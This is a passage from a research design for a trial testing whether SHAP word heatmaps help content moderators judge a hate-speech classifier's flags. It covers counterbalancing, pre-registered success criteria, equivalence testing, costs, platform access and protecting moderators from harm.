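The main risk of a crossover is that one display changes how people use the next. A moderator who learns from the heatmap that the classifier overreacts to the word "gay" will remember this the next day, when they see only the label. The label would then look more useful than it is, and the heatmap's advantage would look smaller. The study can check for this by comparing the moderators who switch displays with the 48 who never see a heatmap. If those who switch do better with the label alone than the 48 do, but only after a day with the real heatmap, they have probably learned something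 lasting from it.

Practice and tiredness can also distort the comparison. In the Snapchat study, every moderator who was slower with tags had seen them in the first round. Four orders are enough for each of the four blocks to appear in every position equally often and to follow each of the others equally often. Twelve moderators in each group follow each order. The sets of posts also rotate, so that no display gets easier posts than the others. The researchers can also exclude the first 20 posts of each block from the speed analysis, as the Snapchat researchers did, though this slightly reduces the sample.

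### What would count for or against the heatmap

The researchers should publish their criteria before the trial starts. With so many measures, one will probably improve by chance, and they could easily decide afterwards that it was the one that mattered. All comparisons in the table are with the label and confidence alone unless otherwise noted.

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Accuracy rises by more than with the random heatmap, and the data rule out a rise of 5 points or more in overreliance | For the heatmap |
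| Accuracy stays within 3 points, decisions are faster than with either the label alone or the random heatmap, and the data rule out the same rise in overreliance | For the heatmap, as a way to save time |
| Accuracy falls | Against |
| Overreliance rises and accuracy doesn't | Against, unless the platform's weights put missed violations first |
| Accuracy stays within 3 points and decisions are slower | Against |
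| The real and random heatmaps help equally | For highlighting, but not for SHAP |
| Only the ratings or the tests of understanding improve | Neither |
| The data allow both a 3-point gain and a 3-point loss | Neither |

The trial needs an equivalence test, like the one Weerts and colleagues used, because a non-significant difference isn't enough to show that accuracy has stayed within three points.

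The platform could reasonably use a heatmap that improves moderators' decisions, even if they fail every test of understanding. But it shouldn't then claim that they understand the classifier. If moderators pass the tests but their decisions don't improve, the heatmap may still suit the engineers who fix the classifier. If the heatmap helps but structured tags clearly help more, the platform should use the tags.

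A heatmap that only reduces moderators' discomfort could still be justified, provided the data rule out a rise in overreliance on the AI. How moderators handle wrong flags on posts that quote an insult should show whether they feel better only because they have stopped reading the whole post.

A good result after one day doesn't show that the benefit will last. Raees and Papangelis point out that few experiments follow how people's reliance develops over time. A heatmap that passes should therefore go to some moderators for two or three months, with the rest as a comparison group. Senior moderators would recheck a random sample of decisions from both groups to see whether overreliance grows as people get used to the colours.

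### Cost, access and harm

Buçinca and colleagues argue for realistic tasks but concede that such tasks are expensive and could slow research down. This trial needs about four hours of judging and three hours of training and tests per moderator, roughly 1,000 hours in total. The answer key adds 80 hours if each of the three senior moderators spends a minute on each post. At $20 an hour for everyone, wages come to about $22,000, not counting the researchers' own time, which is a lot for a university group. On a platform that reviews 100,000 flags a day, a heatmap that slowed each decision by two seconds would use up as many hours as the whole trial in less than three weeks.

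A cheaper study with volunteers can come first. If they can't read the heatmap's colours after 20 minutes of training, or do no better than people without a heatmap at naming the word that lifts a flag, the designers should probably change the display before using moderators' time. Passing both tests would be a reason to run the trial with moderators, which would still be necessary.

The problem of access is harder to solve with money, because platforms control the queue, the classifier and often the right to publish. The Snapchat study shows that a company will sometimes grant access. An outside group could instead recruit contractors directly, as the survey of moderators' mental health did, and use public posts with a published policy. The study would then lack a platform's real queue, and moderators would first have to learn an unfamiliar policy. Where a platform does take part, both sides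 should agree in advance to publish the results whatever they are, because a company that has already built a heatmap has an obvious reason to withhold a bad result.

Reading hateful posts can harm people, so the trial's sessions should replace ordinary review hours, and moderators should read no more of these posts than on a normal day. Text posts are enough to test SHAP on words, so the trial doesn't need violent images. Moderators should be able to skip a post or leave the trial without losing pay. Contractors may find it hard to refuse a request from their employer, so the researchers should do the recruiting themselves and keep individual scores away from managers. Moderators who think they could lose their job over a wrong answer might also escalate far more posts than usual, which would spoil the results.
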